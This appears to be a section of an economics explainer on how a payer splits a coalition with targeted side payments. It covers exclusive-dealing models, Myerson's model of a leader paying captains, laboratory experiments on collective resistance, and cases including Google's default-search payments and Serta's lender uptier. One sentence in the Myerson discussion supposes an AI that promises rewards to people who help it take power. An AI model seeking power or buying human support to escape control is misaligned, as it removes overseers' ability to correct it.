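As predicted, the first bidders often bought more than four votes. When voters were neutral and the rival's prize for winning was 60, the first bidders made offers to an average of 6.3 voters, close to the predicted seven. When the rival's prize was 12, they made offers to an average of 5.6, although the prediction was still seven. They also made offers to fewer voters when the voters disliked the proposal, as predicted.

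They did worse when winning was expensive. With reluctant voters and a rival prize of 60, they should have bought six votes and always won. But about a third of them made no offers, the average number of offers was 3.8, and they won only 49 percent of the time. Those who won had an average of 6.2 votes. They lost some of the time because the rival spent more than winning was worth.

When all the voters had the same preferences, equal offers were enough to make them equally expensive to win back, and between 85 and 100 percent of the winning first bidders achieved this. When the voters' preferences differed and the offers had to be unequal, only about a third did. Fehrler and Schneider suspect that many people in the simpler rounds made equal offers because it was easy, without working out why it was a good strategy.

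When both sides bid at the same time, the predictions explained much less of the variation in how many votes people tried to buy. The three-voter theory suggested that the side seeking change would now win less often, but it won more often, even though its opponents offered more. When voters were reluctant and the opponents' prize was 60, its success rate rose from 49 to 78 percent.

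## When do such offers fail?

In most of the models so far, members know what the payer has offered everyone, the payer keeps its promises, and it can find a substitute for any member who refuses. In practice, a payer often bargains in private, may have no reason to pay once it has won, and may face a member who can keep the resistance going alone. Any of these can make a targeted offer fail, though the payer can sometimes overcome the problem.

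### Offers that members cannot see

All ten customers could see the offers when the seller offered seven of them just over 14 each. In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016) keep Segal and Whinston's model but let each customer see only her own offer. A customer who receives an unexpected offer must then guess what the others received.

Economists usually model this guess in one of two ways. After an unexpected offer, a customer with *passive beliefs* still thinks the others have received the offers she originally expected. A customer with *wary beliefs* assumes that the seller has made the others the offers that suit it best, given its offer to her. Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*, explain that a customer with passive beliefs treats the unexpected offer as a mistake, while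 one with wary beliefs treats it as deliberate.

Paying seven customers out of ten stops working under either kind of belief. With passive beliefs, suppose everyone expects seven customers to get 14 each and sign, while the other three get nothing and don't sign. The seller privately offers 1 to one of those three. She still thinks the seven will sign, so she expects to pay the monopoly price whatever she does, and she takes the 1. The seller can win over the other two the same way. It then needs only four of the seven, so it can offer the other three of the seven nothing and spend 59 instead of 98.

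The seller would therefore never carry out the plan everyone expected. In an equilibrium, people's expectations have to be correct, so there is no equilibrium in which the seller pays seven customers their full loss.

The result is the same with wary customers, though the argument is longer. The plan holds only if every customer refuses anything below 14, since otherwise the seller would pay less. Suppose one of the three unpaid customers gets an offer of 1. She reasons that the seller expects her to refuse, and that its best plan in that case is still to pay seven others 14 each. The rival will then stay out whatever she does, so she should take the 1, which contradicts the requirement that she refuse anything below 14.

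The plan would still work if a customer who was offered 1 assumed that everyone else had also been offered 1. She would expect the others to refuse and would refuse too, so the seller could not save money by cutting its offers. But she would have to believe that the seller was making offers it knew customers would refuse. The plan requires beliefs that Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider strong and unrealistic.

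Exclusion can succeed even when offers are secret. If each customer expects the other nine to sign, she may as well sign for nothing, whatever she would infer from an unexpected offer. When offers are visible, customers who sign because they expect the others to might get up to 98 between them, since they could all refuse if the seller offered less. When offers are hidden, the seller can cut one customer's payment without the others noticing, and she will still sign, so every payment falls to zero.

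This helps explain why Segal and Whinston remarked that hiding the offers would change little. If the customers were about to let the rival in, the seller could still profitably buy seven of them, because a payment just over 14 is worth accepting whatever the others have received. So the rival's entry is not an equilibrium, whether the offers are visible or hidden. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* draws the same conclusion for two customers with passive beliefs. In the only equilibrium there, the seller offers both customers nothing and both accept.

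In this market, secrecy therefore deprives customers of compensation without necessarily preventing the monopoly. Customers who can coordinate would refuse to sign without payment, but then no outcome is stable. If they expect the seller to pay seven of them to sign, it will underpay, and if they expect it to make no offers, it will pay seven to sign.

Secrecy protects members better when one member's price depends on another's departure. Ranked offers could break up the growers' cooperative for 18 because Eve would accept 6 once she saw that Dan would leave. Suppose instead that she sees only her own offer, has passive beliefs and had expected the cooperative to hold. She still expects Dan and Fay to stay, so she wants 12. The other two also want 12, for a total of 36. A buyer who would gain 24 from the break-up could not afford that, unless the growers were already pessimistic.

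Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, extend their result for passive beliefs to other settings, including labour relations, legal settlements and the adoption of new technology.

These results depend on what people believe about offers they cannot see, and neither standard assumption about those beliefs predicts well. Eguia and colleagues ran an experiment in which a supplier made private offers to retailers. About three quarters of the groups played some equilibrium. Of those, 54 percent played the one predicted by passive or wary beliefs, and 46 percent played the one predicted if each retailer assumes the others got the same offer as hers. A different rule, which picks the outcome supported by the widest range of beliefs, was right 94 percent of the time. In the exclusion model, this rule picks the outcome in which customers sign without being paid.

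Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether secrecy makes exclusion harder. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduced sellers' power to exclude a rival profitably. In *Naked Exclusion in the Lab*, secrecy made no significant difference to how often sellers succeeded when they made simultaneous offers. In theory, secrecy should not matter when the seller approaches customers in turn and each can see whether the earlier ones signed. In the experiment's version of this case, sellers succeeded 81 percent of the time when the second customer could see the first one's offer and 74 percent when she could not, which was also not a significant difference.

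A payer who wants members to believe its targeted offers can make them public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that a seller might make a binding announcement or set clear rules for who qualifies for a payment, such as a minimum quantity or a record of loyalty. The seller could still make secret offers to customers who don't qualify, but it would find it hard to avoid paying those who do.

### Promises that fall due after the payer has won

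Suppose the company promises to pay Ada 10 after it has diverted the river. By then she can no longer stop the diversion, and the company saves 10 by breaking its promise. Staying out leaves her 9 worse off than winning alongside Ben and Cal, so she should accept only if she thinks the chance of payment is at least 90 percent. At 50 percent, she would need a promise of at least 18. Below 37.5 percent, even a promise of 24, everything the company stands to earn, would be too little.

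If the company pays in advance, it has to trust Ada instead. Once she has the 10, she still does better by suing, because she would lose 1 instead of 10. The company is safe only if taking the money commits her not to sue, as an exclusive contract commits a customer who cannot cheaply break it.

Paying by instalments doesn't solve the problem when the members' decision is final. Suppose the company pays Ada a little at a time until the deadline for going to court. On the last day, she will stay out of court only if the company still owes her at least 9. The next day she can no longer sue, and the company has no reason to pay what it owes. Instalments work better when the payer continues to need the member, as Weingast's ruler needs the beneficiary to stand by in every round.

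Myerson analyses a continuing relationship of this kind. A leader recruits captains to win power and needs them again whenever a challenger appears. He isn't trying to split the captains, who are his own supporters, but they have the same reason as Ada to doubt that he will pay after he wins.

In Myerson's numerical example, with a year as the unit of time, an island yields its ruler 90 a year, and a challenger appears once every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning. A captain will then fight if he is paid 2.5 a year for as long as the leader rules. Paying all 30 captains takes 75 a year and leaves the leader 15.

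With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, keeping these promises is worth 100 to a leader who has just won, while taking the whole 90 a year until the next challenger overthrows him is worth 360. He would therefore rather break his promises, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

Whether a leader can recruit anyone depends on what his captains can do to him if he cheats one of them. Myerson compares an absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately, with leaders whose captains meet in a court.

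| Type of leader | What happens if he cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain withdraws his support | About 12 captains |
| With a weak court | All the captains withdraw, and he falls to the next challenger | About 16 |
| With a strong court | The captains bring him down at once | About 38 |

If every leader can choose the force that suits him best before a battle, each ends up with 30 captains. Against rivals of that size, a leader can recruit supporters only if those supporters have the power to remove him.

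An absolute leader has much the same temptation as the seller who makes secret offers. He can stop paying some captains without the rest finding out, and the rest will keep fighting for the same pay, not knowing that their chances have worsened. A court makes this harder, since even one captain's absence can warn the others. A captain has no reason to make a false complaint, because it would end his own income.

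A weak court can only refuse to fight next time, so its threat depends on how soon a challenger is likely to appear. With even odds in each battle, the leader in the example could credibly promise such a court at most 40 percent of his income, but the 30 captains need 83 percent. If a challenger appeared only once every 50 years, he could credibly promise no more than 14 percent. Promises are therefore least credible when the payer expects to be secure after winning.

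Advance payments can help an absolute leader a little. If he could replace captains at no cost, he would have no reason to pay them. In Myerson's model, he can make replacing them costly by giving each new captain an advance equal to the pay the captain would expect before the next challenge, which is five years' pay if challengers appear every five years. But he still cannot keep more captains than he would have reason to go on paying.

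A payer who wants to reward people after it wins may therefore have to let them organize against it. This undercuts the strategy of dealing with members separately, because the payer breaks up one coalition by creating another that could turn on it.

A court can sometimes serve the same purpose, if Ada has a written contract and the company cannot ignore a judgment. A reputation may also be enough. Myerson cites Xenophon's example of Cyrus the Great, who became known for rewarding his captains generously after victory. But a reputation for generosity is valuable only to a payer who will need supporters again. People would have the same reason to doubt an AI that promised to reward them after it took power, because it might no longer need their support.

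### Members whom the payer cannot replace

The farmers' lawsuit needs all three of them, so the company can choose which one to buy off. A coalition is stronger if one member can resist alone. Chen and Zápal study *veto buyers*, customers so large that the rival will enter to serve just one of them. The seller needs every veto buyer's signature to exclude the rival, so each veto buyer can hold out for compensation for her full loss, however many others have signed.

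Suppose a market has two customers. The small one has the usual π of 10 and x\* of 14, and the large one is twice the size, with a π of 20 and an x\* of 28. The rival would earn 5 from the small customer and 10 from the large one. Entry costs 8, so the rival will enter if and only if the large customer is free.

A seller that must offer both customers the same amount would have to pay them 28 each, 56 in all, to gain 30. Chen and Zápal show that one veto buyer always makes exclusion unprofitable for a seller limited to uniform offers. If the seller can target its offers and both customers answer at once, it pays only the large one 28, gains 30 and keeps the rival out.

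The result changes if the seller approaches the small customer first. If she refuses, the seller will still do best to pay the large customer 28, and she will pay the monopoly price anyway, so she signs without being paid. The seller is then sure of 10. Signing the large customer too would cost 28 and add only 20, so the seller stops there and the rival enters.

| | Seller | Small customer | Large customer | Rival |
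|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer at once | +2 | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Small customer answers first | +10 | −14 | 0 | +2 |

When the seller makes sequential offers, the seller and the rival both do better and nobody is worse off. The small customer gains nothing, however. Resistance brings in the rival, but she still pays the monopoly price because the threat to buy off the large customer was enough to make her sign. With identical customers, by contrast, sequential offers made exclusion easier.

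Chen and Zápal find the same pattern in larger markets when the seller's gain is close enough to the customers' loss. If there is at least one veto buyer, every other customer signs without being paid, the veto buyers don't sign, and the rival enters. The seller could often exclude the rival at a profit, but it earns more by leaving the veto buyers unsigned, since signing each one would cost more than it brings in. Without veto buyers in the market, the seller would exclude the rival without paying anyone.

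A seller that makes sequential offers can sometimes close the market even when there is a veto buyer. Suppose there are two small customers and one three times as large, and the seller needs the large customer and one of the small ones. If π is 10 and x\* is 14 for each small customer, and both are three times as high for the large one, the seller pays the large customer 42, gets a small customer's signature for nothing, and gains 50. It cannot start with the small customers, because if one refused, signing the other two would cost 56, more than the 50 it would gain, and it would give up.

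If π rises to 12, the seller could afford the 56, so a small customer can no longer stop the exclusion by refusing. Both small customers then sign for nothing and bring the seller 24. Excluding the rival by paying the large customer would leave the seller with only 18, so it lets the rival in. A payer with more to gain can therefore leave the strongest member alone and exploit the weaker ones.

When members answer at the same time, a payer can overcome veto buyers if the others are profitable enough. If signing all the veto buyers is enough to exclude the rival, the payer can afford to sign them when their share of the market is below π/x\*, the same threshold as with identical customers. A refusal does not always mean that the payer has failed. Chen and Zápal give an example in which the seller makes an offer that it expects a small customer to refuse, because her refusal weakens another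 small customer's position and makes that customer willing to sign for nothing.

### When to expect a targeted offer to work

A targeted offer is most likely to succeed under these conditions:

- The payer would gain more than the full loss of the members it needs (N*π* > N\**x**), or it can approach members one at a time and survive some refusals.
- Members can see enough to know that the others will give way, or each paid member gets enough to accept whatever the others do.
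- The payer pays when the member's acceptance becomes final, will go on needing that member, or would face punishment for breaking its promise.
- No member can keep up the resistance alone, or paying such a member in full is both affordable and more profitable than leaving that member free.
- Members care mainly about their own payoffs, cannot cheaply break the deal, and have no better offer from a rival bidder.

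## What do people do when they face these offers in experiments?

The models predict that members will take a payment whenever it leaves them personally better off. Economists have tested this by paying students to play the seller and its customers, or Weingast's ruler and the two groups he tries to divide. The payers often succeeded, but less reliably and at a higher price than the models predict. One reason is that a sizeable minority of members turned down deals that a purely self-interested person would accept.

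### One seller and two buyers

Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens ran the experiment in *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* at the University of Copenhagen in 2010, with 198 students. Each group had one seller and two buyers, and nobody played the rival. The rival needed both buyers, so the seller could keep it out by signing only one (N = 2, N\* = 1). Each buyer earned 500 points if both refused the seller's offers. If either signed, each earned 165, plus any payment she had accepted. The seller earned 50 if the rival entered and 500 minus its payments to buyers if not.

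A buyer's loss (x\*) was therefore 335 points, or 6.70 kroner (about 90 euro cents). The seller gained 450 points by shutting out the rival, which was enough to compensate one buyer in full but not both. The students played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned about €19 for 90 minutes.

| How the seller made its offers | Exclusion predicted | Exclusion observed | Average paid when it succeeded | Seller's average earnings | Both buyers' average earnings |
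|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at once | 0 to 100% | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers, at once | 100% | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One at a time, first offer visible | 100% | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One at a time, first offer hidden | 100% | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

When both buyers answered at once, letting the seller target its offers made no significant difference to how often it succeeded. Uniform offers already succeeded more than half the time, because the seller needed only one buyer to sign. Most uniform offers were between 136 and 235 points, and buyers accepted 36 percent of these. A buyer who refused could expect the other buyer to refuse about 64 percent of the time, which made refusing worth about 214 points, only slightly more than the average offer of 194. Because the difference was so small, many buyers signed.

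Sellers also made little use of the tactic the theory recommends. Only 27 percent of their pairs of targeted offers gave one buyer more than her full loss. Those pairs earned the seller 119 points on average, compared with 183 for the rest. A seller who pays 336 keeps at most 164. Buyers also accepted only 71 percent of offers above 335, although signing was then the better choice regardless of what the other buyer did. Sellers did best, averaging 208, when they made both buyers mid-sized offers and relied on at least one to doubt the other.

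### When buyers can talk

The Copenhagen buyers could not communicate. Landeo and Spier had already studied a similar market, also with one seller and two buyers, in which some buyers could exchange non-binding messages about what they intended to do before they answered.

When buyers could not talk to each other, targeted offers excluded the rival no more often than uniform ones, as in the Copenhagen experiment. Targeted offers did exclude the rival more often when buyers could talk. Talking lowered the exclusion rate when the seller had to treat both buyers alike.

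This fits the theory. Buyers who agree to refuse a modest uniform offer have no reason to break the agreement, but a buyer offered more than her full loss would lose money by keeping it.

When buyers could talk to each other, Landeo and Spier's sellers became more generous if they were limited to uniform offers and made more divide-and-conquer offers if they were free to target. The contrast therefore means that a seller who can target its offers has a way around an agreement between buyers, while a seller who can't must try to outbid it. It doesn't mean that talking harms buyers who face targeted offers.

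Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of buyers and the threshold, and allowed only uniform offers. When buyers could talk, exclusion was again less likely. A higher threshold also made it less likely, since fewer buyers then have to refuse to stop the seller. The number of buyers had no significant effect, although a laboratory market is too small to test Hume's remark about a thousand neighbours.

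The rival can also help buyers coordinate. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, had a fourth participant play the rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused. Buyers refused together more often when the rival could send them messages after they saw the seller's offers.

In both of their studies, Landeo and Spier also had a computer make some of the offers, copying those that human sellers had made in earlier sessions. The buyers who received these offers knew this, and they signed less often than buyers who received offers from a person. One possible explanation is reciprocity, since a buyer may feel she owes something to a person who makes a fair offer. She may also be reluctant to leave a human seller with nothing. So concern for other people can help the payer as well as the coalition.

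### Why the first buyer still wanted money

In theory, a seller who approaches the buyers one at a time should pay at most 1 point, because if the first buyer refused, the seller could still profit by paying the second to sign. But the Copenhagen sellers offered first buyers more than 180 points on average. Once the first had signed, they offered the second only about 5.

First buyers rejected almost every offer of 35 points or less. When offers were visible, they accepted 43 percent of offers between 36 and 135 points, 63 percent between 136 and 235, and 82 percent between 236 and 335. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* compares this pattern with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People in that game often reject small shares.

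But first buyers also had a selfish reason to refuse small offers, because the seller often failed to carry out the threat that was supposed to make them sign. After a first refusal, sellers offered the second buyer more than 335 only about 60 percent of the time. Second buyers rejected 25 to 30 percent of those offers, so the rival entered after 49 percent of first refusals when the first offer was visible and 57 percent when it was hidden. At those odds, a buyer who cares only about money should want about 164 points to sign in the first case and 191 in the second. Sellers' average offers, 182 and 186, were close to these amounts.

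The second buyers' refusals are harder to explain by self-interest. A second buyer who was offered more than 335 knew that the first had refused, so by signing she would take 335 points from him. Second buyers who signed after a first refusal accepted about 350 on average, which left them only about 15 points better off, worth 4 euro cents. Those who refused may have felt loyal to the first buyer or resented the seller, and some may have made a mistake. The seller might have won over some of them by paying more, since it could have offered up to 450 without making a loss.

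Past success may also make buyers harder to divide. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same students played first with uniform offers and then with targeted ones. In that version, approaching the buyers one after the other raised the exclusion rate only if the second buyer could not see the first one's terms. Boone, Müller and Suetens suggest that the buyers' good results under uniform offers gave them something to aim for later.

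### The ruler game with and without talk

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, tested the game in which a ruler takes from a victim and pays a beneficiary to stand by. When the two could not communicate, rulers left both of them alone in only 7 percent of rounds. When they could tell each other their intentions, without being bound by them, rulers left both alone in 25 to 37 percent of rounds, depending on whether the two talked before or after the ruler chose. If the beneficiary cared only about money, talking should have made no difference. Rigdon and Smith (2010) replicated the finding that communication reduces attacks.

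The members wrote different messages when the ruler could read them, and rulers used what they read to choose whom to attack.

Cason and Mui's 2014 study of repeated play added 378 students to 144 from the earlier experiment, at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States. The instructions avoided political language, so the ruler was "Person 1" and chose an "earnings square". Sessions lasted about 50 rounds, and students typically earned US$25 to US$40 at Purdue and A$30 to A$60 at Monash. After the ruler chose, members who could talk told each other privately which of their two options they intended to pick.

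Some groups changed every round. Others stayed together for eight rounds, for all 50 rounds, or until the roll of an eight-sided die separated them. The table shows average results after the first 20 rounds.

| How long a group stayed together | Rounds with an attack, no talk | Rounds with an attack, with talk | Divided attacks defeated, no talk | Divided attacks defeated, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
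| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random, eight rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| All 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Rulers still attacked in at least two thirds of rounds when groups played repeatedly but could not talk. Repetition reduced attacks significantly only when groups stayed together for all 50 rounds. The evidence was weaker when they stayed together for eight rounds, and the change was not significant when a die decided how long they stayed together. Strangers who met for a single round but could talk did about as well as people who stayed together throughout but could not talk.

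Rulers soon learned to attack one member at a time. Nearly half of the attacks on both members came in the first ten rounds, when the members defeated 69 percent of them. After that, more than 95 percent of attacks targeted only one member.

The payoffs help explain why rulers persisted. A ruler gets 8 from a successful attack, nothing from a failed one and 6 from leaving both members alone, so attacking earns more on average as long as the chance of joint resistance is below 25 percent. Without talk, members defeated between 7 and 14 percent of divided attacks on average, well below that level. With talk, they defeated between 15 and 27 percent, which made attacking much less profitable.

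However, results varied so widely between sessions that the averages are a poor guide to how any one group will behave. Where members could talk and stayed together for all 50 rounds, rulers attacked in 10 percent of rounds in one session and 94 percent in another. Members defeated 89 percent of the divided attacks in one of the six sessions, but no more than 15 percent in the other five.

### Punishing the beneficiary who resists

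A ruler who meets the same people again can punish a beneficiary for resisting, and many did. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler attacked in at least six rounds. In nine of these, only the beneficiary resisted the first attack, and the ruler made her the next victim in eight. In 13 others, both members resisted the first attack, and the ruler then attacked the beneficiary in ten.

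But the beneficiary had also resisted before most of the successes. In 30 eight-round games, the ruler attacked at some point but then left both members alone for at least half the rounds, including the last. In 26 of these games, the beneficiary had resisted an attack.

We can't infer a beneficiary's chances from these counts, because Cason and Mui sorted the games by how they ended. A separate analysis of all the repeated games found that after a beneficiary resisted, the ruler was significantly more likely to switch victims, and also significantly more likely to stop attacking. Resisting was therefore risky, and the beneficiary's prospects depended largely on whether the other member would resist on her behalf in turn.

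To test how much the fear of punishment mattered, Cason and Mui ran another version of the eight-round game and shuffled the members' labels every round. The ruler could see that a beneficiary had resisted but could not identify that member in the next round. After the first 20 rounds, beneficiaries resisted 30.2 percent of attacks, compared with 12.8 percent when the labels stayed fixed. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, without communication between the members.

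Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the ruler no longer being able to punish, but shuffling the labels also took away his ability to reward. With fixed labels, he can pay the same beneficiary 9 in every round. Once the labels are shuffled, each member is equally likely to be the beneficiary, who gets 9, or the victim, who gets 2. If the attacks continue, each can expect an average of 5.5 a round, less than the 8 they would each get if the ruler left them alone, so even a selfish beneficiary might want to resist. The result is good evidence that hiding members' identities protects them, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing the threat from that of removing the bribe.

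### Members who resist against their own interest

In a single round, a beneficiary who joins a successful resistance gets 7 instead of 9, and one who resists alone gets 8. Yet beneficiaries resisted about 10 to 30 percent of the time and victims about 30 to 60 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Cason and Mui explain this with *social preferences*, meaning that some people care about others as well as their own payoffs. In their model, some members are purely selfish and others dislike seeing the ruler profit from an attack. Neither member can tell which type the other is. If a beneficiary dislikes the attack enough, she would rather have 7 with the ruler defeated than 9 with the ruler successful. But she still prefers 9 to 8, so she resists only if she thinks the victim probably will too. Her concern for others turns the game back into a stag hunt, where communication can help.

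The messages in the experiment fit this account. The figures below combine the four versions of the game in which members could talk.

| Who said they would resist a divided attack | Number of attacks | Both members then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

The victim's promise to resist revealed little on its own, since almost any victim would like help. The beneficiary's promise was much more informative, because a selfish beneficiary gains nothing by promising to resist and then standing by, while one who wants to stop the attack has good reason to tell the truth. About a third of the time, beneficiaries said they would resist. When they said they would not, victims could avoid wasting money on a hopeless fight, and it became less common for only one member to resist.

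Members' current messages also predicted their behavior better than their past actions did. A beneficiary who had resisted in the previous round might have changed her mind after seeing the result, but she could use a message to tell the victim what she planned to do now.

In these messages, members could choose between only two options. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let members write whatever they liked, and joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. Members could also exchange several messages before deciding, but most of the increase came from letting them write in their own words. If a ruler with the payoffs above faced a 58 percent chance of joint resistance, an attack would earn him 3.4 on average, compared with 6 for leaving both members alone.

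A coalition therefore does not need everyone to be principled. A ruler with these payoffs should stop once he expects to lose more than one attack in four, so a minority of beneficiaries who are willing to resist could be enough to deter him if victims can find out who they are. The threshold is this low because the ruler gains little from a successful attack. If success earned him 24 instead of 8, he would attack unless he expected to lose at least three times in four.

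Cason and Mui infer that a ruler may want to discourage people from caring about one another. He could also choose beneficiaries who care least about the others.

### Small stakes, two members and students

Acting on principle cost little in these experiments. A second buyer in Copenhagen could protect the first for a few cents, and a beneficiary at Purdue gave up roughly 20 US cents by joining a successful resistance. Fewer people might refuse a payment worth a year's income. Resisting also carried little risk, because a ruler in the laboratory could take a few points but could not imprison anyone.

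Smith varied the number of buyers, but the Copenhagen experiment and Cason and Mui's ruler game had only two members. Each member could therefore decide the outcome whenever the other was ready to resist, and the two needed to reach only one agreement. In a group of a thousand, a member who resists on principle might give up just as much without changing the outcome. A two-member game is also a weak test of sequential offers, because the first buyer has to look only one step ahead.

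The participants were mostly students deciding for themselves, while the members of real coalitions are often firms, unions or parties. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) addressed part of this problem by having a group make each decision. Rulers attacked and members resisted at the same rates as when individuals played, and communication again helped deter attacks. This suggests the results don't depend on each player being a single person, although a few students deciding together are very different from a union with elected leaders and a history of strikes.

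The experimenters also guaranteed every payment, both what the seller offered to buyers who signed and each beneficiary's share. These experiments therefore could not test whether people accept a promised side payment from someone who might not pay it.

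## What do real cases show?

Real cases involve far larger stakes than the experiments, but nobody publishes the payoffs. To compare a case with the models, a researcher has to identify the payer and the members, then work out how many members the payer needed and what it gave them.

### Exclusive dealing in court

Rasmusen and colleagues checked their theory against major US Supreme Court decisions on exclusive dealing. It did not apply to any of the three most important ones, because no seller in those cases could have hoped to sign up enough of the market.

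| Case | The exclusive deal | How much of the market it tied up |
|---|---|---|
| *Standard Stations* (1949) | Standard Oil required its filling stations to buy all their gasoline from it | Standard sold less than a quarter of the gasoline in the western United States, and over 75 competitors remained |
| *Tampa Electric* (1961) | A coal company was to supply all of a Florida utility's coal for 20 years | About 1 percent of the region's coal market |
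| *Jefferson Parish* (1984) | A New Orleans hospital used a single group of anesthesiologists | About 70 percent of patients in the area studied went to other hospitals |

The threshold in these markets is unknown but was surely higher than this. Rasmusen and colleagues think the hospital probably just wanted its anesthesiologists to cooperate with each other.

*Lorain Journal* (1951) comes closer. The only newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, was in the payer's position, and local advertisers were the members. The newspaper refused to print their advertisements if they also advertised on a new radio station, WEOL. A radio station may need a large part of a small town's advertising to survive, so the threshold could have been within reach. An advertiser who expected the others to obey had little reason to hold out, which would explain how the newspaper could exclude a rival without paying anyone.

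Rasmusen and colleagues raise three objections to their own reading. First, advertisers in a small town might belong to the same church and could easily have agreed to resist, although there were at least 54 of them. Second, WEOL was already on the air, so advertisers had something to lose by leaving it. Third, the law professor John Lopatka and the economist Andrew Kleit argued that the newspaper's policy affected only about 15 percent of the station's revenue. If everyone knew the station could survive that, nobody had reason to think resistance was hopeless. WEOL earned returns of 2 and 11 percent in the two years of the boycott, and it is unclear whether the station could have lasted on that.

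### Google's payments for default placement

In 2020 the Justice Department and several states sued Google over much larger payments. Google gives Apple, Samsung, mobile carriers and browser makers such as Mozilla a share of its advertising revenue for making its search engine the default. It paid them $26.3 billion in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through these contracts.

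Here Google pays the distributors, which are the coalition's members and could resist by giving the default to a rival. As in naked exclusion, the harm depends on scale. Search engines improve by learning from what users type and click, and Mehta found that the contracts kept rivals from getting enough queries. The contracts covered about half of American searches. Roughly 28 percent of all searches came through Apple, 19 percent through Android phones and 2 percent through other browsers. Mehta did not have to decide how many queries a rival needs, so the threshold is unknown.

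Mozilla was a small member in the model's sense. It relied on Google for most of its income, and its refusal would have brought a rival very few queries. Apple's refusal would have mattered much more. In 2020 Google estimated that without the default on Apple's devices, it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its queries there and about $28 billion to $33 billion in net revenue. Roughly a fifth of American searches might then have gone elsewhere. Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine, had about 6 percent at the time.

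Apple therefore looks more like a veto buyer, whom the payer has to compensate no matter how many others have signed. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, under a contract that gave Apple 36 percent of Google's revenue from searches in Apple's browser. That price also fits a veto buyer, since Apple would have settled for far less if it had thought Google could do without it.

But Apple doesn't lose from the monopoly the way the customers in the model do. Advertisers pay the higher prices and users put up with any loss of quality, and neither group signed the contracts. In that respect Apple is closer to the beneficiary in Weingast's model, who takes a share of what the ruler collects from someone else. Apple could also have built its own search engine, so Google may have been paying a possible rival to stay out.

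Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that no price from Microsoft would have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing, because it was not good enough. His testimony supports Google's claim that it won on quality. It also makes the $20 billion Google paid Apple harder to explain, unless Google was worried about something other than Bing.

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep paying for default placement, because a ban could have seriously harmed distributors that depend on the money. That December he limited default contracts to one year.

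In the model's terms, the payer can still make targeted offers, but it has to win the members over again every year. Sharing data changes the threshold instead. A rival that starts with better data needs fewer queries of its own, so Google would have to win over more distributors to keep it small.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets the payments continue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that Google would otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future default placements, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replied that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)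 reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Serta's lenders

When a company borrows from many lenders, the loan agreement usually ranks them equally and divides repayments in proportion to what each is owed. In an *uptier*, the company lets a majority of them exchange their loans for new ones that it must repay first. The company is the payer, the lenders are the members, and the right to be repaid first is the side payment.

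The best-known example is Serta Simmons Bedding, an American mattress maker. In 2016 it borrowed $1.95 billion, according to Seward & Kissel's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Bankruptcy Court's Ruling on Lenders' Sacred Right*. In 2020 a group of the lenders exchanged about $1.2 billion of their old loans for $875 million of new ones with priority over the remaining old loans. They also lent another $200 million, which ranked first, according to *Excluded Lenders v. Serta*, a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). Changing the 2016 agreement required a majority of the loans by value, and the favoured lenders approved the change with what ABI calls a "bare majority".

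The favoured lenders accepted about 73 cents in new loans for each dollar of old ones. To see why they might, suppose a company owes 10 to each of ten lenders but is worth only 60. If it fails, each lender gets 6. If six of them first exchange their 10 for a claim of 7.3 that is paid before the others, each of the six gets 7.3 instead.

| | Each of the six favoured lenders gets | Each of the four excluded lenders gets |
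|---|---|---|
| Company worth 60, no deal | 6 | 6 |
| Company worth 60, deal | 7.3 | 4.05 |
| Company worth 45, no deal | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Company worth 45, deal | 7.3 | 0.3 |

The company's debts fall from 100 to 83.8, and it spends nothing. Everything the six gain comes from the other four. If the company's value then drops, the four bear almost the whole loss.

A debt exchange can help the lenders who stay out of it. In one of Segal's applications, a struggling company offers its lenders shares in place of their loans. Each lender who accepts reduces what the company owes, which makes it more likely to repay those who refuse. In an uptier, by contrast, each lender who accepts pushes the others further back in the order of repayment.

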